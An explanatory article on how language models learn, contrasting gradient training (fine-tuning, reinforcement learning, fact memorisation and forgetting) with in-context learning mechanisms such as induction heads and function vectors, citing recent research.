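# Gradient training and in-context learning: two kinds of learning in language models

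## How gradient training changes a model's weights

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers can change its behaviour by training it, which alters its weights, the numbers stored inside the network. Users can also change its behaviour by putting new information or a few examples into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This leaves the weights unchanged, and researchers call any resulting improvement in-context learning.

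A language model can learn the same fact from its prompt or through training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on invented facts, most of which contradict ordinary knowledge, such as the claim that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Without the relevant fact in the prompt, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly. With it, the model got 91%, under a lenient grading that accepts any answer containing the fact. The researchers also trained the model a little further (fine-tuning), in one version on 24 short texts about each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. They then asked the questions without the fact in the prompt.

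Putting the sentence about Zorvathine in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so once the sentence is deleted, the model is exactly as it was before. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model uses the changed weights to answer every later question, whether it concerns metals or French grammar. The changes also harmed unrelated abilities. After the team had trained twenty facts into the model one after another, its average score on a test of arithmetic, general knowledge and format-following fell from 81% to 62%.

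### From text to prediction

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number in a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries.

The network works with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights, also called parameters, are the stored numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same while an ordinary deployed model answers. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion of them, and Kimi K3, the largest open model as of mid-2026, has 2.8 trillion. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from its weights and the current input, so they differ for every prompt.

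A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. The network looks up a stored list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write a sentence, the system uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

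Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's list of numbers separately, and an attention part, which lets information move between tokens. For every token, the network computes three lists called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, converts the matches into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values in proportion to those shares. In "the cup fell because it", the average for "it" might take 70% from "cup" and the rest from other words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + Mask)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is their length, and the mask excludes later tokens.

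The technical literature calls these shares "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are activations. The network computes them for each text and then discards them. Training stores the matrices that produce queries, keys and values.

A model can look back only as far as its context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at one time. By the mid-2020s, context windows ranged from hundreds of thousands of tokens to millions. Text outside the window affects the answer only if training on it changed the weights.

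### One training step

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

A toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooled" and "heated". The text so far is "Zorvathine melts when", and the correct next token is "cooled". Each token's score is a single weight multiplied by an activation of 1. Both weights start at 0, so both scores are 0 and each token has probability 0.5. The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

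The gradient is the list of answers to one question, asked of each weight: if this weight rose slightly, how fast would the loss rise? With softmax and cross-entropy the answer is simple. It is the token's probability minus its target (1 for the correct token, 0 for the other), multiplied by the activation. For "cooled" that is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5, and for "heated" it is (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 0.5. The update rule is

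new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

With a learning rate of 1, the weight for "cooled" becomes 0.5 and the weight for "heated" becomes −0.5. On the next forward pass, "cooled" has a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. A second step on the same example would raise the probability to 0.82. The gains shrink because the size of each update depends on the error, which is also shrinking. Each update also depends on the activation. If the activation had been 0, neither weight would have changed, because neither would have affected the prediction.

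A real network has many layers between a weight and the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient through them by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. If a score comes from two weights in a row, score = w₂ × (w₁ × x), then the effect of w₁ on the loss is the effect of the score on the loss, times w₂, times x. The program keeps the activations from the forward pass, starts with the error at the output and works back layer by layer, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. Backpropagation only computes the gradients, and a separate program, the optimiser, uses them to update the weights.

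Training in practice follows the same principle as the toy example, with two complications. Each update averages over a batch of text, which was 32,768 tokens for the small models in *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026). Most developers also use an optimiser from the Adam family, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, so the step is no longer simply proportional to the error.

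### Targets and rewards

Developers apply this procedure in stages, which differ in where the error signal comes from.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each point in a text, such as a web page, the model predicts the next token, and the token that actually follows is the target. This has the form of supervised training, since every prediction has a given correct output, but Xiao and Zhu class it as self-supervised because the targets come from the text itself, without labeling. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same cross-entropy loss, but the targets are answers that someone has chosen, such as good replies to users' requests.

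Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it uses no target. The model generates an answer, a program or another model scores it, and the update makes the tokens of well-scored answers more probable. In the toy example, the model would draw "cooled" half the time, receive a reward of 1 and undergo exactly the update worked out above. Otherwise it would draw "heated", receive a reward of 0 and, in the simplest version of the method, stay unchanged. As before, backpropagation computes the gradients and an optimiser changes the weights.

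Reinforcement learning is gradient training as much as pretraining is, but it is much worse at teaching a model a fact that the model would not have produced by itself. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) showed this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained the same adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Some training examples asked for a random code that appeared only in the answer. They measured how much the adapter retained in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and a random two-digit code contains 6.6 bits. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the eight-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. For a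 two-digit code planted 64 times, the model sampled 1,536 answers during the GRPO run, and at most ten of them matched the code.

Reinforcement learning is usually thought to store less than supervised training because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer, while a supervised target carries the content of every token in it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a task that takes over a million tokens to attempt yields less than one bit per million tokens generated. Reinforcement learning does still store some information. Tan and colleagues used both methods to train a model on three-digit addition, raising its accuracy from 77% to about 94%. The supervised adapter then held about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement learning adapter held about 57.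 When the model already produces an answer often, that answer is rewarded often, and training stores some of it.

Every stage of gradient training makes a lasting change that affects all later inputs and may damage something the model learned earlier. The ability to take in arbitrary facts from outside is specific to supervised training, which includes pretraining. Researchers have measured how many repetitions a fact needs in this kind of training and how much a weight can hold.

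### How many exposures a fact needs

In the toy example, one step produced most of the learning because the learning rate was 1 and there was nothing else to learn. Real training takes small steps, and each step combines gradients from thousands of tokens that favor different changes to the weights. The few tokens that state a rare fact contribute little to any one update.

Lu and Zhang measured how recall of a fact depends on the number of times it appears in training. They wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people, mixed them into ordinary web text so that each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, and trained small transformers from scratch on the mixture. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. When Lu and Zhang trained with less precise 4-bit arithmetic, the final loss was only about 2%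 worse, but the model needed 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, so the loss was a poor guide to how well the model learned facts.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found a similar pattern with 2,048 invented facts in varied wording. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further gain took more repetitions than the last. Their main result is that, in a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure to a fact in the other language was worth less than 1% of an exposure in the language of the question.

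Ten exposures is not a fixed threshold for learning a fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with a billion parameters learned about 8% of the facts that occurred only one to ten times in its training text. The model was larger than Lu and Zhang's, and the test was looser, since one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as learned. The model also forgot about 5% of the facts that occurred more than a thousand times, which shows that a model can learn a fact and lose it within a single pretraining run.

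Fine-tuning can be quicker, presumably because there is less competing text. Tan and colleagues' supervised adapter retained 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit secret after twelve exposures. Longer content needed more exposures. The adapter retained only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit identifier after three exposures, and 18.9 after twelve. By comparison, stating a fact once in the prompt was enough for 91%.

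### How much a weight can hold

The best-known estimate of a model's capacity to store knowledge is two bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on synthetic biographies and calculated the minimum information each model must contain to recall them as well as it did. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the result was about two bits per parameter for every architecture they tried. With 100 exposures, it was about one. An exposure is one encounter with the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large corpus may include thousands of exposures to a famous fact and one to an obscure fact. At two bits each, 7 billion parameters hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

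That figure is for clean data. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens filler, the model's capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the drop at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

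Other methods give figures of the same order. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) removed everything a model could learn as a general pattern and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues also used random sequences and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter for adapters on a small model, and 3.95 when they trained all of that model's weights.

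In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that models can store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, tuning the training settings thoroughly and allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Capacity would then grow exponentially with width, far faster than the number of parameters.

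I̶t̶ 

matters what one counts, though. The logarithmic figure leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and itself grows with the number of facts. A weight stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information, so a large enough set of random facts must take up weights in proportion to its size, and in these models the embedding table has to carry much of the load. The result is good evidence that earlier experiments stopped training too soon to find the maximum. It does not show that storage is nearly free.

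Models in use look more like the older picture. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on up to 1,400 factual questions ranging from common knowledge to the very obscure. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, although reasoning per parameter has improved quickly over the same period. A better method can replace many worked examples, but a model has to store a fact like the founding year of an obscure museum, because it can't be derived.

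### Overwriting

Learning one fact through gradient training can erase another. After its first step, the toy model gives "cooled" a probability of 0.73. If its next training example is a sentence about an ordinary metal, where the activation is again 1 but the correct token is "heated", the weights move to −0.23 and 0.23, and the probability of "cooled" drops to 0.39. The update rule does nothing to preserve what the model learned from earlier examples. This interference is weaker in real networks, because different texts produce different activations and so most strongly affect different weights, but the overlap can still do a lot of damage. Researchers call the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training catastrophic forgetting.

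O'Neill and colleagues showed how severe this forgetting can be by training a model on twenty facts, one after another. When they trained each fact as one statement repeated in two formats, the model afterwards answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly, under strict grading. When they trained each fact through 24 varied examples, it answered 46% correctly. Surprisingly, using varied examples for the newer facts helped the model retain the older ones. In a separate experiment, the team trained one fact, then ten more, and chose repetition or varied examples independently for each part. Retention of the first fact was 8–9% when the later ten were bare repetitions and 44–48% when they were varied, and how the first fact was trained made little difference. This may be partly because repeating one sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied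 text.

Developers commonly reduce forgetting by mixing some of the old data into the new, as Xiao and Zhu describe. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), longer pretraining makes a model forget more when developers fine-tune it later.

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two in Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning forgot less while matching or beating fine-tuning on the new task. They attribute this to the model training on its own outputs, which keeps the updates close to what it already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method could reach, and also found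 that reinforcement learning forgot less. In their experiments, the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after training predicted how much it forgot. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which covers a single 3-billion-parameter model, that distance did not fully account for the forgetting, and reinforcement learning forgot less but adapted more slowly. These results fit the planted secrets, since a method that mostly reinforces what a model already produces adds less new information and overwrites less of what is there.

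"Overwriting" may be too strong a word. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the standard account, that new updates can overwrite the weights on which earlier tasks relied. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier by repetition. Training had made the original statement more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact trained in later, as if the newer fact had interfered with the older one. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on the probability of one sentence per fact, and they did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

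## How a model learns from its prompt while its weights stay fixed

When a model picks up a fact from its prompt, its weights don't change, so it overwrites nothing. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this kind of learning widely known as in-context learning. They trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and gave it tasks purely as text. The prompt held an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction and one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as fitted into a window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Fine-tuning for a new task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. No system that answered without looking anything up had done better, including systems fine-tuned for the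 task.

Brown and colleagues described two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining adjusts the weights over a huge variety of text. In the inner loop, which runs inside the forward pass, the trained model adapts to whatever text it is processing. They called this inner loop "in-context learning". They left open whether the model learns a task from scratch there or recognises one from pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) later put this question in terms of probability in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

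### What counts as in-context learning

Most research has used the narrow, few-shot form, in which the prompt contains several pairs of inputs and outputs, then a new input. A prompt might read "hello → bonjour, thank you → merci, goodbye →".

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that learning from examples in the prompt is only one kind of in-context learning. They count any task in which the context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions. This means that the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence so far must beat the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position. (Without the position, reciting a fixed list would count.) On this definition, models learn in context from instructions, explanations, definitions of new words and descriptions of a role to play, and even when they work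 out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". The minimal case is a memory task, in which a model reproduces a list of numbers after a delay. Lampinen and colleagues include it because a trained model can reproduce lists that never occurred in its training.

One could object that a definition this wide makes the term meaningless. They reply that a model that reads a new definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly has learned something by any reasonable standard. That seems right for the invented metal Zorvathine. It is less convincing for their simplest examples, such as matching a verb to a plural subject, where "learning" adds little to "using the context". A workable compromise is to count improvement at a task and the use of new information as learning, but not every use of context.

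Retrieval is different from in-context learning, although the two often occur together. In many products, a separate program searches the web or a database and inserts the passages it finds into the prompt. In-context learning starts only once a passage is there. The model can also retrieve from the prompt itself, for example by repeating a phone number that appeared earlier, which is close to the memory task. Few-shot learning usually involves more than repeating text. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

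In-context learning also does not require step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A model can produce the answer "Yellow" in a single forward pass. Written steps become part of the context, so a model can draw on them as it does on the user's text, and they may help it use a new fact. But a model can also reason at length about a problem that contains nothing new to learn, such as a long multiplication.

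### An induction head, token by token

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning involves two attention heads. The attention part of each layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses its own stored matrices to compute queries, keys and values, and adds its result to the token's list of numbers, which later layers use.

Suppose the software splits "Zorvathine" into the tokens "Zor" and "vathine", and the prompt is "Zorvathine melts when cooled. The smith heated Zor". The prompt has ten tokens, counting the full stop. It follows the pattern A B … A, where A is "Zor" and B is "vathine", so the model should continue with "vathine".

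1. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives most of its attention, at every position, to the token just before. At position 2 it therefore copies information about "Zor" into the numbers for "vathine".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at position 10 from the current token, "Zor". It computes the key at position 2 from numbers that now include the copied information, so query and key match.
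3. If the match at position 2 scores 5 and the other nine positions score 0, softmax gives position 2 a share of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94% of the attention.
4. The value at position 2 carries the identity of the token there. The head adds it to the numbers at position 10, which raises the score of "vathine" as the next token.

The weights contain a procedure that works for any A and B, so the model can apply it to Zorvathine, even though that word was absent from its training data and the weights store nothing about it. The circuit needs two layers because the keys in the second layer must include information that a head in the first layer has already moved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this K-composition, where K stands for keys.

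Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They examined 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just when the models suddenly became much better at using context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, and the proposal depended on looser matching, in which the earlier token only resembles the current one.

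Later work on small models suggests that these heads play a causal role but are not the whole mechanism. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), switching off the strongest induction head in Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, reduced a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while switching off the feed-forward part of the same layer reduced it by 2.16.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Copying explains "vathine" but not "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model compresses the examples into a single list of activations, called a task vector, which later layers apply to the new input.

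To test this, they separated the processing of the examples from the answering of the query. They ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples and replaced the arrow's activations in that layer with the recorded ones. Because the first prompt ended in a dummy query, the recorded activations contained no information about corn. Over 18 tasks and seven open models, this method kept 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the recorded activations, accuracy was 10–20%.

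The researchers also tested what happens when the examples and the task vector conflict. The examples in the prompt put verbs into the past tense, but the researchers inserted the task vector for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For these tasks, the examples seem to affect the output mainly through the vector. The tasks were simple, though, and every answer was a single token.

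Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar object to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated the task. During these runs, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they selected the ten heads with the largest effect. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task.

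Adding this vector to a bare query, about a third of the way up the network, raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests included only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector can restore. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word "usually means", adding the vector for opposites raised the share of opposites from 0.3% to 67.7%. Function vectors had little effect when added in the last layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow and do not contain the answer themselves.

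A function vector is largely the sum of what the separate examples contribute. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted one vector per example by blocking attention to all the others. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Each example's weight in this sum depends on how informative it is. For example, "Rome → Rome" fits both "copy the word" and "capitalise the word", whereas "apple → Apple" fits only the second. In prompts that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the relevant heads gave more attention to the unambiguous ones. This difference grew when the examples could exchange information through attention.

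### Which mechanism does most in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads of each kind by replacing their output with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Heads that score high as one kind tend to score fairly high as the other, so they also disabled induction heads while sparing any that ranked in the top 2% of function-vector heads, and disabled function-vector heads while sparing any that ranked in the top 2% of induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it a lot, and the gap widened with model size.

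This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because the two teams mostly measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Predicting long documents and performing a task from ten examples evidently depend largely on different heads.

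In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model acquire the more complex function-vector heads, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

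*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, late 2026) complicates the comparison. It studies prompts in which, for example, the label "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows unpleasant ones. No pretraining text could have taught this mapping, so the model must get it from the prompt. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the circuit resembles an induction circuit, but it matches classes instead of tokens. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the activations of the label after it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in higher layers match the class of the new sentence against these stored classes and copy the corresponding label, though no single head is essential. Switching one sentence in the prompt to the opposite class changes the answer, and patching in the outputs of twenty of the higher-layer heads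 from the switched prompt reproduced about 60% of that change.

The usual test for induction heads, which uses repeated sequences of random tokens, can miss heads of this kind. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads that score highest on this test inhibit the reading heads. Disabling those sixteen increased the model's preference for the correct label by about one nat, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. So Yin and Steinhardt's result is evidence against literal copying as the main mechanism of few-shot learning in larger models, but it doesn't rule out a more abstract form of matching.

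A single added vector probably could not do this for every task. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that additive task vectors can implement only rank-one predictors, roughly those whose outputs all vary along one direction. Such predictors cannot handle a task that pairs many inputs with many unrelated outputs. Function vectors are the best-supported explanation for familiar tasks such as translation or opposites. When the prompt sets up arbitrary labels, the model seems to look up matching examples. Both findings come mostly from short prompts and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues' vectors also worked in a model with 70 billion parameters, but inserting a vector shows only that it can produce the behaviour, and a model of that size may also produce it in other ways.

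### Where the learned content sits, and when it disappears

Gao and Gao also located where the model stores what it learns from the prompt. They swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the correct answer, and then transplanted activations from the swapped prompt into the original. In Qwen3-4B, the values at the label tokens in nine of the 36 layers accounted for 86% of the reversal. When they replaced one sentence with another of the opposite class, the effect ran mainly through the keys at the label token. The values therefore carry the label's identity, and the keys carry the class of the sentence before it. They found no step in this lookup that resembles a gradient update, which is relevant to the claim that in-context learning is implicit gradient descent.

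Keys and values are activations, but a deployed system keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it does not have to recompute them for the entire text every time it generates a word. In each of its 36 layers, Qwen3-4B computes eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. Its cache therefore grows by 73,728 numbers (36 × 8 × 128 × 2) with every token. After the model has processed the sentence about Zorvathine, the fact is stored in these numbers and in any activations the model computes from them while it answers.

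The fact disappears when the software clears the cache and the next prompt leaves the sentence out. Deleting only the sentence's own cache entries would not remove it cleanly, because attention has already moved information from the sentence into the entries of later tokens, just as the previous-token head put "Zor" into the numbers for "vathine". To restore the earlier state exactly, the software has to rerun the model on the shortened text.

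Software can make a prompt's content last longer. Some providers save the cache of a long document and reload it for the next question about the same document. Chat products with a "memory" feature save notes as text and insert them into later prompts. Neither method changes the weights, and the model can use the saved content only in conversations where the software supplies it again.

### How gradient training produces the ability

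Models develop induction heads and function vectors through the ordinary training step described earlier, without anyone programming them in, when they train on text in which earlier words help to predict later ones. For example, a news report that names an unfamiliar person will probably repeat the name a few sentences later. Weights that copy the name from the context lower the loss when it recurs, so the update strengthens them. Storing the name in the weights helps much less, since it may never come up again in training.

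In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues examined which properties of the training data matter for in-context learning. Instead of words, they used handwritten characters from Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. In each training sequence, a small transformer saw eight labelled images and had to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could always succeed by storing labels in its weights. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also read its label from the context.

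They then tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they showed the model four examples each of two characters that were not in its training data, randomly labelled 0 and 1. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For in-weight learning, the model had to name a character from training that did not appear in the context, and the chance of guessing correctly was usually 1 in 1,600.

More bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less in-weight learning, and so did using more characters, each of which then appeared less often. In-context learning also became stronger when a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can have several meanings, and when the drawings of each character varied more. These conditions make it harder to store a fixed answer in the weights, or easier to find it in the sequence.

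No model in these experiments kept both abilities, although large language models have both. Making some characters more common than others allowed a model to keep both. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the x-th most common item is proportional to 1/xᵅ. With α = 0, every character was equally common, and the model learned only in context. With a large α, it memorised the common characters but lost the ability to learn new ones from context. At α = 1, where the most common character appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth, it did well on both tests. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this distribution. The model did not store the rare characters in its weights at any α, and its accuracy on them stayed at chance.

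Recurrent networks, an older design, compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Chan and colleagues could not get them to learn in context, but Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in recurrent networks trained on artificial text, so Chan's result does not hold for every kind of data. The definition of in-context learning doesn't require a transformer, as *Nested Learning* (2025) points out.

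In-context learning can also fade as training goes on. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data that allowed correct predictions either from the context or from information stored in the weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to in-weight learning. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change. This pattern held across a range of model sizes and datasets.

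Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a theory of when each kind wins. Their simplified model combines two predictors:

prediction = α × g + (1 − α) × h.

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each input. It is unrelated to the α of the Zipfian distribution. The in-weight predictor, g, ignores the context and stores a separate answer for every input. Like a simple induction head, the in-context predictor, h, averages the labels in the context and gives more weight to examples similar to the query. The excess error of g shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of times the input has occurred in training. The error of h has a floor that depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains, and more training on that input does not remove this floor.

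So h is better for a rare input, and g eventually overtakes it for a frequent one. For example, if the excess error of g were 10/N after N occurrences and that of h stayed at 0.1, the switch would come at the hundredth occurrence. This explains why rare items promote in-context learning and why it can fade, since items that are rare at first accumulate over a long training run. The explanation doesn't cover the case that Singh and colleagues studied, where both routes can be equally accurate. In experiments on data of this kind, Chan, Chen and colleagues found some conditions under which in-context learning persisted. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to memorise certain data, and it lost some of its ability to learn from context.

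Ordinary pretraining does not seem to cause this fading, at least in the Pythia models, whose few-shot accuracy rose gradually until the end of training. A possible reason, based on the theory, is that a large body of text always contains many names and facts too rare to memorise. Fading is a greater concern for developers who train repeatedly on a small, fixed dataset.

Training data also affect when a model relies on its context. Gao and Gao found that the reading heads in pretrained models copy labels much more readily once some label has occurred twice. Small transformers trained from scratch showed no such dependence when the context was always reliable. They then changed the data so that prompts without a repeated label had an unpredictable answer. Four of five training runs learned this version of the task, and all four developed the dependence.

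### Four questions that separate the two kinds of learning

Either kind of learning can produce a correct answer about Zorvathine. The table lists four questions about the process for telling the two kinds apart, with answers for an ordinary fine-tuning run and for an ordinary deployed transformer that reads a prompt.

| Question | Gradient training | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The weights | Activations, including the cached keys and values |
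| What computes the change? | Backpropagation computes gradients from an error or reward, and an optimiser applies them | The forward pass, with fixed weights and no error signal |
| How long does it last? | Until someone trains the model further or restores an older copy | While the text, or its cache, remains in the context |
| Which later inputs does it affect? | Potentially every input to any copy with the new weights | Only later tokens in the same context |

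Even within one prompt, a fact at the end cannot change the activations of earlier tokens, because the attention mask excludes later tokens. If the question comes before the fact, the model processes the question without the fact and can combine them only from the fact onward.

Some methods combine features of both kinds of learning. They compute gradients while a model is in use and temporarily change its weights for a single task. To Lampinen and colleagues, such methods suggest that the boundary between the two kinds of learning is partly an artefact of how developers currently design and train models. They add that the boundary still matters in practice because the two mechanisms generalise differently.

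## Whether learning in context is gradient descent carried out inside the model

Several groups of researchers have argued that in-context learning is gradient descent carried out inside the model, even though a forward pass changes no weights and receives no error signal from outside. Gradient descent means repeatedly applying the update rule from the toy example.

The claim that learning in context is gradient descent has three versions. The weakest is that a transformer can have weights that make its forward pass compute the result of gradient descent. A stronger version is that language models acquire such weights in pretraining and use them to learn from prompts. The third is that any effect a prompt has on the output could also be produced by some change to the weights. Neither the first nor the third establishes what a model like Llama actually does with a prompt.

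### Fitting a line in the forward pass

Most work on capacity uses linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight line to data. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers on this problem. Every training sequence has its own hidden rule, such as y = 2x. The transformer is given some inputs with their outputs, then a new input, and is trained to predict the new output. Because the rule changes from sequence to sequence, the weights have to hold a method for working out the rule. The trained transformers came close to the accuracy of least squares, the standard formula for the best-fitting line.

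Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues asked what the method was in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022). They proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent on such problems, and they compared trained transformers with textbook algorithms. Small models behaved like gradient descent and bigger ones like least squares, according to the summary in Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*

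Their construction needed several layers in sequence for one gradient step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) presents one that needs only a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without softmax.

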